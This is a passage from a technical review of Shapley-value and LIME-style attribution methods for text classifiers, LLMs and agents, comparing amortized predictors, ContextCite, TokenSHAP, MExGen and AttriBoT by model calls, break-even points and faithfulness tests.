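Suppose the predictor scores the words in "not bad film" as 0.2, 0.1 and 0. A mask that keeps only "not" gives an actual change of −0.1, so the predicted 0.2 is 0.3 too high. A mask that keeps only "bad" gives −0.4, so the predicted 0.1 is 0.5 too high. Training therefore pushes the score for "bad" down harder than the score for "not", and because the total has to stay at 0.3, some of the score moves from "bad" to "not". The average error is lowest when the scores equal the Shapley values, which are 0.3, 0 and 0. Jethani and colleagues prove that this holds in general if the predictor is flexible enough and has enough data.

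On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model calls per input to match one run of the predictor. Sampling paired orders needed 200 to 500.

Their image experiments include training times, which give a first estimate of when training a predictor saves time. On CIFAR-10, training took 694 minutes and explaining 1,000 images with KernelSHAP took 454 minutes, so the predictor saves time after about 1,500 images. On Imagenette, a smaller dataset of larger images, it saves time after only about 135. But GradCAM, a gradient-based method, explains 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in 0.38 minutes, so the predictor would need to explain about two million images to save time compared with GradCAM.

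FastSHAP did badly in its one test on text here. Yang and colleagues trained it for three days on an A100 and got correlations of 0.18 on Yelp and 0.23 on MNLI. They had to hold two BERT models in memory, which limited them to one text at a time with 32 masks. They argue that this amounts to imitating KernelSHAP with 32 samples, which is unreliable. However, a predictor can average out the noise in individual texts, so the unstable training they describe seems a better explanation for the low correlations. The result is weak evidence about how well FastSHAP could work on text.

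### The break-even point

For precomputed scores, the break-even point is

texts = (training texts × cost of scoring each) / (cost per text of the alternative − cost of a prediction)

SampleShapley with 25 orders took 183.72 seconds per Yelp review, so scoring 5,000 reviews would take about 255 GPU hours. The estimates below use that time per review and Yang and colleagues' timings. The time for three orders is scaled down from the time for 25. The estimates leave out the time needed to train the predictor and to compute the scores for tuning and testing it.

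| Alternative | Seconds per review | Correlation with reference | Break-even, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| SampleShapley, 25 orders | 184 | 0.84 | 5,000 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 123 | 0.70 | 7,500 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 33 | 0.51 | 27,500 |
| SampleShapley, 3 orders | 22 | 0.60 | 42,000 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 3.5 | 0.24 | 269,000 |

The fairest estimate is about 42,000 reviews, from the comparison with three-order SampleShapley, because its correlation is nearly the same as the predictor's (0.60 against 0.61). The first row favors the predictor too much, because the predictor is much less accurate than the method it replaces, and the last row favors it too little, because KernelSHAP's rankings are unstable at 200 samples.

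These numbers also depend on the software, because SampleShapley ran slowly for the number of calls it makes. At 3,750 calls per 150-token review and 65 calls a second, the 5,000 reviews would take 80 hours instead of 255. Calculating the break-even against KernelSHAP with 200 samples from model calls lowers it from 269,000 reviews to about 94,000.

Training on less accurate scores may save even more model calls. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows that a predictor can learn the right scores from very noisy ones if the noise averages out to zero, though the noise slows training. If the training scores are biased, the predictor learns the wrong scores.

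They tested this on images with 196 patches. A predictor trained on KernelSHAP scores from 512 samples was much more accurate than those scores. In another test, they gave both approaches the same total computation, about 2,440 samples per image, including the computation used to train the predictor. The predictor had the lower error at every dataset size from 250 to 10,000 images. Someone who has to explain a whole dataset anyway can therefore benefit from a predictor with far fewer than 42,000 texts.

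SampleShapley is well suited to producing training scores with few model calls because it is unbiased even with one order. With two orders per review instead of 25, scoring 5,000 reviews would take about 20 hours, and the break-even point against KernelSHAP with 200 samples would fall to about 21,500 reviews. The saving on text is uncertain because the predictor might need more reviews to reach the same accuracy, and this experiment used images.

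### Spending calls on the doubtful texts

A prediction can also serve as a starting point. Yang and colleagues add it to the contributions from a few random orders, so it counts as one more order. (Their algorithm divides the total by the number of orders without counting the prediction, which inflates the scores but doesn't change the ranking.) On Yelp, this gave the following correlations with the reference:

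| Orders | SampleShapley alone | With the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The prediction helps most when there are few orders. It is about as accurate as three orders, so it should probably count for more than one order.

*Selective Explanations*, by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, fits this weight to data and runs SampleShapley only for texts whose predicted scores look unreliable. They test two ways to find those texts. One trains 20 predictors with different seeds and measures how much their scores disagree. The other trains another network to estimate the predictor's squared error. The user chooses what share of texts keep their predicted scores unchanged. The rest get a weighted average of the predicted scores and a SampleShapley explanation with 12 orders, and the weight depends on how uncertain the prediction is.

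Both ways of finding poor predictions worked. On Yelp, the half of the texts with the most certain predictions had a mean squared error below 0.07, compared with 0.11 for all texts. On Toxigen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements, the figures were 0.007 and 0.032. On both datasets, sorting the texts by the error-estimating network's estimates worked almost as well as sorting them by their true error.

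Additional sampling also improved the worst explanations. When 20% of the Yelp texts received it, the worst 4% of explanations had a better rank correlation than the worst 10% did before. On Toxigen, replacing doubtful predictions with the 12-order scores alone increased the squared error, while the weighted average reduced it. The average didn't improve the rank correlation over the sampled scores alone, so anyone who needs only a ranking can skip the weighting at 12 orders.

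The average number of calls is still high. For a 150-token review, 12 orders take 1,801 calls, so sampling for 20% of reviews takes about 360 calls per review on average. In a deletion test on Yelp, Monteiro Paes and colleagues came close to the high-quality explanations by sampling for 60% of the texts. At that rate, the average is about 1,080 calls per review, only 40% fewer than sampling for every text.

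### Predictors that read the model's internals

Yang and colleagues' predictor takes only the text as input, so it has to learn from examples how the classifier treats each word. Several newer predictors also use the explained model's internal values. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes one called AT2, which uses the weights that each of the model's attention heads gives to earlier tokens. Simply averaging these weights gives an unreliable explanation, because some heads are much more informative than others. AT2 instead learns how much each head should count by removing random parts of the input in a set of training examples. It can then score the parts of the input behind a new answer using weights the model has already computed. AT2 was about as faithful as methods that repeat the removals for every example.

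*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the same design to models that reason about images, to show which image regions matter while the model is still writing. Training on 2,000 examples with 32 masks each took about 4.5 hours on one GPU. For one Qwen model, the method takes 0.024 seconds per ten tokens, compared with 2.6 seconds for AttnLRP, a gradient-based method of similar faithfulness. By these figures, the time saved exceeds the training time after about 63,000 tokens, or about 20 reasoning traces of 3,000 tokens each.

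In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a predictor to measure how much a model's answer about an image comes from the text of the question alone. The predictor needs two model calls and takes 0.13 seconds, while KernelSHAP with 1,500 samples takes 23.37 seconds. They trained it on precomputed scores instead of using FastSHAP's design because FastSHAP runs the explained model on new masks at every training step, which takes a lot of computation when the model is large.

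The training set had roughly 9,800 examples with 512 masks each, which required about five million model calls. Training the predictor therefore takes fewer calls than running KernelSHAP with 1,500 samples once there are more than about 3,300 predictions to explain. However, KernelSHAP with 200 samples matched the 1,500-sample results slightly better than the predictor did, and it raises the break-even point to about 25,000 explanations. The comparison used one summary score per example, which is easier to predict than a score for every token.

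### What the predictor gets wrong

A predictor explains only one version of one model. If a company retrains its classifier every month and explains 20,000 reviews a month, it will never reach a break-even point of 42,000 reviews unless it can reuse the old predictor with little new data.

Predictors can also fail without any visible sign. In an example from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, a classifier labelled a pizza review negative partly because of the words "not amazing", but the predictor missed them and wrongly highlighted "Better than". Yang and colleagues expect similar mistakes on rare words. The uncertainty estimates may not catch these mistakes, since 20 predictors trained on the same scores can all make the same one, and a network that estimates errors has also been trained on few unusual texts. A safer check is to run SampleShapley on a random sample of the texts being explained.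 At Yang and colleagues' speed, this takes about five hours for 100 reviews with 25 orders each.

More training data doesn't remove a bias in the training scores. If padding distorts the classifier's output in a consistent way, the predictor will learn to reproduce the distortion. Training directly on a faithfulness test has a similar problem. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains an image predictor to do well on tests that delete or insert pixels in order of importance, so good results on those two tests are partly built in, as they were for local search.

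## What changes when the explained model is a large language model?

For a classifier, v(S) is the probability of one label. A large language model (LLM) returns text, such as a summary or an answer, and writes it one token at a time. To use LIME or SampleShapley on an LLM, one first has to turn that text into a number. The prompt may have thousands of tokens, and each LLM call takes far more computation than a BERT call.

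### Turning an answer into a number

If token probabilities are available, the usual choice is to measure how likely the model would be to write its original answer with part of the prompt missing. Suppose the answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, so the answer's probability is 0.36. If removing a sentence from the prompt lowers the last token's probability to 0.05, the answer's probability falls to 0.036, and its natural logarithm falls by 2.3.

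*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) averages the log probability over the answer's tokens, which turns 2.3 into 0.77. This makes scores easier to compare between short and long answers, without changing how the sentences rank for one answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the log-odds of the whole answer. For a long answer, this is almost the same as the log probability, because the probability of any exact wording is tiny. Both scores need only a single pass over the original answer, so the model doesn't have to generate a new one.

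Some services return only text, so the model has to write a new answer for every altered prompt, to be compared with the original answer. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) compares the two answers' TF-IDF vectors, which can be badly misleading because they reflect only which words the answers contain. If every word counts equally, "The drug is safe" has a similarity of 0.89 to "The drug is not safe" and 0 to "Yes, you can take it".

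Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried several measures that use a language model to compare meanings. Explanations based on BERTScore, which matches words by their meaning in context, came closest to those based on log probability, so BERTScore is a reasonable default for services that return only text. They recommend log probability where it is available, because explanations based on it performed well under every measure they tested.

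*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) treats the prompt's words as voters who elect an answer. A word gets credit for an answer whenever adding the word raises that answer's probability. The method doesn't need a list of possible answers in advance, because it adds new answers as altered prompts produce them.

### Noise from random generation

LLMs usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. This randomness adds noise to similarity scores, but not to the probability of a fixed answer.

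Suppose two answers to the full prompt have an average similarity of 0.9. The original answer has a similarity of 1 to itself, so leave-one-out gives even an irrelevant word a score of about 0.1. That offset is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect the ranking. But if the similarity has a standard deviation of 0.1 between draws, words whose true scores differ by 0.05 will often swap places. Averaging ten answers per altered prompt reduces the standard deviation to about 0.03 but takes ten times as many calls.

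This noise affects SampleShapley less because averaging over many orders reduces it, along with the noise from random filler words. If a word's marginal contributions have a standard deviation of 0.2 across orders, the random answers raise the variance from 0.04 to 0.06, so SampleShapley needs 50% more orders for the same precision.

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that randomness can also break the efficiency axiom. In the Shapley formula, each intermediate coalition's value adds to some words' scores and subtracts the same total from others. If the model writes a new answer each time the formula uses a coalition, the two amounts no longer cancel in the sum of the scores. Storing one answer per coalition restores the axiom and, for ten features, cuts the calls from 10,240 to 1,024. However, one unusual answer then affects every score that uses it. Storing the average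 of a few answers per coalition would reduce this noise and still satisfy the axiom.

*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) addresses a similar problem. It scores ambiguous phrases by how much clarifying them reduces the uncertainty of the answer. In theory this reduction cannot be negative, but it can come out negative if answers are sampled separately for each coalition. The method therefore samples answers only for fully clarified questions and computes the values of all the other coalitions from that pool.

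### Tokens or sentences

Take a prompt of 2,000 tokens that consists of 40 sentences with 50 tokens each. The table gives the number of model calls and of prompt tokens processed when the altered prompts simply leave out the removed text:

| Method | Calls, 2,000 tokens as units | Tokens processed | Calls, 40 sentences as units | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 2,001 | 4.0 million | 41 | 80,000 |
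| LIME, 5,000 samples | 5,000 | 5.0 million | 5,000 | 4.9 million |
| SampleShapley, 100 orders, walks | 200,100 | 200 million | 4,100 | 4.1 million |

Scoring sentences instead of tokens cuts computation by a factor of 50 for leave-one-out and 49 for SampleShapley. LIME's computation hardly changes because its number of samples is fixed, but it gets 125 samples per score instead of 2.5. Replacing removed text with placeholders would keep every prompt at its full length and roughly double the tokens processed for LIME and SampleShapley.

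Giving each sentence only one score hides the effect of individual words. If "Patients with kidney disease should not take this drug" scores highly, the reader can't tell whether "not" affected the model's output.

Scoring the sentences first and then the tokens in the highest-scoring ones recovers some of this detail. Leave-one-out on 40 sentences and then on the 150 tokens of the top three takes 191 calls and about 380,000 tokens, less than a tenth of what scoring every token would take. But if two sentences state the same fact, leave-one-out scores both near zero, and the second stage skips their tokens.

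### MExGen: from paragraphs to phrases

MExGen, a framework by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, works in stages. It can start by scoring paragraphs or sentences and then divide the highest-scoring units into phrases or words. At each stage it uses leave-one-out, L-Shapley or C-LIME. C-LIME is a version of LIME that draws ten masks per unit and removes at most three units at a time.

For the 40-sentence prompt, C-LIME takes 400 calls, or ten per sentence. If MExGen then divides three of the sentences into five phrases each, scoring the resulting 52 units takes another 520 calls. Scoring all 200 phrases from the start would take 2,000. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) treats even ten masks per unit as often too many and uses a number that grows only logarithmically.

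The tests covered 100 articles from each of two summarization datasets and 200 questions from SQuAD. The table shows how much the value function fell as the test removed up to 20% of the tokens, most important first. A larger drop is better, but only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Dataset and model | Leave-one-out | C-LIME | L-Shapley | SHAP's partition explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
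| XSUM, DistilBart | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 10.7 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 18.4 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBart | 13.2 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 28.3 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 59.9 | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

The partition explainer used about as many calls as whichever of C-LIME and L-Shapley used more. Leave-one-out used about a tenth as many calls as C-LIME and reached 86% to 98% of C-LIME's result. C-LIME never removes more than three units, so it measures something close to leave-one-out, and the extra calls bring only a modest gain. The largest model here, Flan-UL2, has 20 billion parameters and is old by current standards.

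### ContextCite: a sparse fit over sentences

ContextCite explains which sentences of a context, such as a retrieved article, led the model to write a particular statement. For each mask, it keeps or removes each sentence by a coin flip and measures the log-odds that the model writes the statement. It then fits a Lasso regression to the results. In one example, 32 masks were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

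Ordinary regression could not estimate 99 unknowns from 32 outputs. Lasso can if only a few sentences matter, and in that example only two did. This is the sparsity assumption behind SPEX, applied to single sentences instead of interactions. The assumption would fail if, for example, the model were asked to count the complaints among 98 customer comments, because every comment affects the answer.

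Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They measured how much the log probability dropped when they removed the top one, three or five sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. As in the deletion tests on words, no method can beat leave-one-out when the test removes only one unit.

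Choosing which sentences to remove by coin flip also helps with redundancy. A quarter of the masks remove both sentences in any given pair, so if either sentence is enough to support the statement, each gets about half of the credit.

### TokenSHAP: sampled coalitions of tokens

TokenSHAP runs the model on every prompt with one token missing and on a random sample of other coalitions. A token's score is the average similarity for the coalitions that contain it minus the average for those that don't.

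TokenSHAP's score is essentially the Banzhaf value described earlier, not the Shapley value, even if one runs every coalition. With few samples, it can be further from the Shapley value. If TokenSHAP used only the three single deletions of "not bad film" with the classifier's values from before, "film" would score (0.1 + 0.4)/2 − 0.8 = −0.55, although the word never changes the output. The ranking would be the same as for leave-one-out.

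The number of samples is a fixed share of all coalitions, so it grows exponentially. Horovicz and Goldshmidt found that random coalitions improved on the single deletions only from a share of about 40%. That is 409 calls for ten tokens and 419,430 for 20. (Their pseudocode takes the smaller of two numbers where it must mean the larger, and as printed it would never draw a random coalition.)

The main test of TokenSHAP measured whether random words inserted into prompts got lower scores than the real words. The average difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when Llama 3 rated the words, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show no difference, so the test was too noisy to prove much.

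### Reusing computation

Altered prompts share most of their text. When an LLM processes text from left to right, its internal values for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same 30 sentences, the model can store its values for those sentences and reuse them.

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) applies this to leave-one-out. When sentence 31 is removed, the model reuses its computation for the first 30 sentences and processes only what follows. In the 40-sentence example, this lowers the number of tokens processed from 80,000 to 41,000. The measured speed-up was 1.6 times instead of the theoretical two, and the scores were almost exactly the same.

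How much reuse saves depends on the method. Consecutive texts in a SampleShapley walk differ by one sentence, so about half of each text is reusable, and 100 orders would take about 2.2 million tokens instead of 4.1 million. Coin-flip masks soon diverge, so reuse saves only about a tenth of the work, even after sorting 32 of them to put similar beginnings together.

AttriBoT saves much more by using a smaller model from the same family. The large model writes the answer, and the small one computes how the answer's probability changes when text is removed. On HotpotQA, sentence scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. Combining a smaller model with prefix reuse and a first pass over whole paragraphs made leave-one-out over 300 times faster.

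Liu and colleagues also found AttriBoT far more efficient than ContextCite, but they measured agreement with the large model's leave-one-out scores. ContextCite estimates a different quantity, so the comparison does not show which explanation is more faithful.

TextGenSHAP gets the model's answers faster by keeping a tree of all the answers so far and checking in one decoder run whether the new answer is among them. If it is, the model doesn't have to write it token by token. Otherwise the model writes it normally and TextGenSHAP adds it to the tree. This doesn't change the results, and it works well because most altered prompts lead to an answer the model has already given.

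TextGenSHAP also scores documents first, then looks for important sentences and words only in the highest-scoring ones. For ten documents and 100 orders, ordinary sampling took 12 to 20 hours on one A100, while TextGenSHAP took about an hour or less. With ten orders, the time for T5-XXL fell from about two hours to five minutes. When the model encodes each document separately, TextGenSHAP can reuse the encodings for any subset of documents, and scoring the documents took under ten seconds.

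### Few enough units to test every subset

Sampling may be unnecessary if the units are whole components of a prompt. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 subsets of five components that developers add to LLM agents (programs in which a model works through tasks in steps, often with tools). The value function was the average score on 100 questions, so the Shapley values measure each component's contribution across a benchmark and don't explain why the model gave a particular answer.

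For Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, tool use had a Shapley value of 0.177, while planning had −0.029 and memory −0.016. Tool use alone scored better than all five components together.

Exact enumeration removes sampling error but not the noise in each measurement. Tool use alone scored 0.284 in the run of all 32 subsets but averaged 0.233 over ten random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.039. That standard deviation is larger than the Shapley value of every component except tool use.

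Interactions seem to matter less among prompt components than among words. In Liu's results, a sum of separate component effects explained 92% of the variation, and adding pairwise terms worsened predictions for held-out subsets. Liu reports that *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) explained 72% to 77% of the variation on arithmetic tasks with pairwise terms.

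*SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores the steps in skills, which are written instructions that agents follow. The experiments covered every subset of steps for three skills with 9, 10 and 11 steps, which took 512, 1,024 and 2,048 versions of the instructions. Each version ran on three tasks, so the largest skill took 6,144 agent runs.

Their method for reducing model calls runs at most 243, 300 and 363 versions. It gives priority to versions that differ by one step from many already run, because each such pair gives a marginal contribution. In a pilot with ten steps, 99 versions gave 206 marginal contributions, compared with 130 from random orders. When few versions were run, the error was lower than for random and paired orders. The saving is modest for nine steps, because 243 is nearly half of the 512 possible versions.

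### Faithfulness tests from 2025 and 2026

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, an explanation can miss the influence of a sentence in the prompt, because the reasoning may repeat what the sentence says. Suppose a prompt mentions that a bridge opened in 1912, and the model writes "The bridge opened in 1912, so it is over a century old" before answering "Yes". If one deletes the sentence from the prompt but keeps the written reasoning, "Yes" stays as likely as before, and the deleted sentence scores zero.

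*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) scores how much each generated step depends on the prompt and on earlier steps, then traces this graph of dependencies back to the prompt. It tests the resulting explanations by removing prompt sentences in order of importance and measuring the probability of the output. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, with 500 examples from two datasets, using the graph improved all five underlying attribution methods in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. This is good evidence for including the intermediate steps, but it doesn't show which underlying method to choose for a given number of model calls.

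In the SkillShapley tests, removing the steps with the highest exact Shapley values lowered the success rate faster than removing the steps that leave-one-out ranked highest. Leave-one-out produced many ties because a success rate over three tasks can take only four values. The test also favours Shapley values somewhat, because it averages the success rate over all remaining subsets instead of removing steps only from the full instructions.

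The 2026 tests on decision models, described earlier, give the clearest comparison of LIME, KernelSHAP and leave-one-out at known numbers of model calls. Delaunay also checked whether 512 masks were enough. For the log-odds version of KernelSHAP, the rankings from 512 and 1,024 masks had a rank correlation of 0.86, so the ranking was still changing a little even on short inputs.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which tests attribution methods on six LLMs, repeats the warning that results depend on how the test removes tokens. They also depend on the choice of questions. If the model can answer a question from its training alone, removing the context changes little, and low scores for every sentence are correct. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) is about this case.

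### Long prompts and agents

The 40-sentence prompt has about 1.1 trillion coalitions, too many to compute exact Shapley values and check the estimates against them. The exact checks on agents cover at most 11 units. None of the long-prompt tests described here reports how much the scores change between random seeds, or compares methods at an equal number of processed tokens, so it is unclear whether 32 masks, 400 masks or 100 orders would give a stable ranking for a 20,000-token prompt.

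Agents are even harder to explain, because computing one value of v(S) can require a whole run. If an agent takes 30 steps and reads 20,000 tokens at each step, one run processes 600,000 tokens. Leave-one-out over 40 instructions then takes about 25 million tokens, and 100 SampleShapley orders take about 2.5 billion, not counting repeated runs to average out randomness.

The units being scored may also change during the run. Without the first instruction, an agent may open different files and get different search results, so the later steps of the original run no longer exist to be scored. Liu and colleagues therefore limit their method to a fixed set of steps. They also warn that when each step needs the previous one's output, removing any step can make the whole task fail. A high score then shows only that the step was necessary, not that its instructions were good.

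Recent papers address parts of the problem. *MeClear* (2026) uses sampled orders to score an agent's stored memories, and *Tokengeist* (2026) traces attributions through multi-turn conversations. It takes less compute to keep the record of the original run fixed and measure how removing an instruction changes the probability of each recorded action. This avoids rerunning the agent, but it misses any effect that comes from the agent taking a different sequence of actions.
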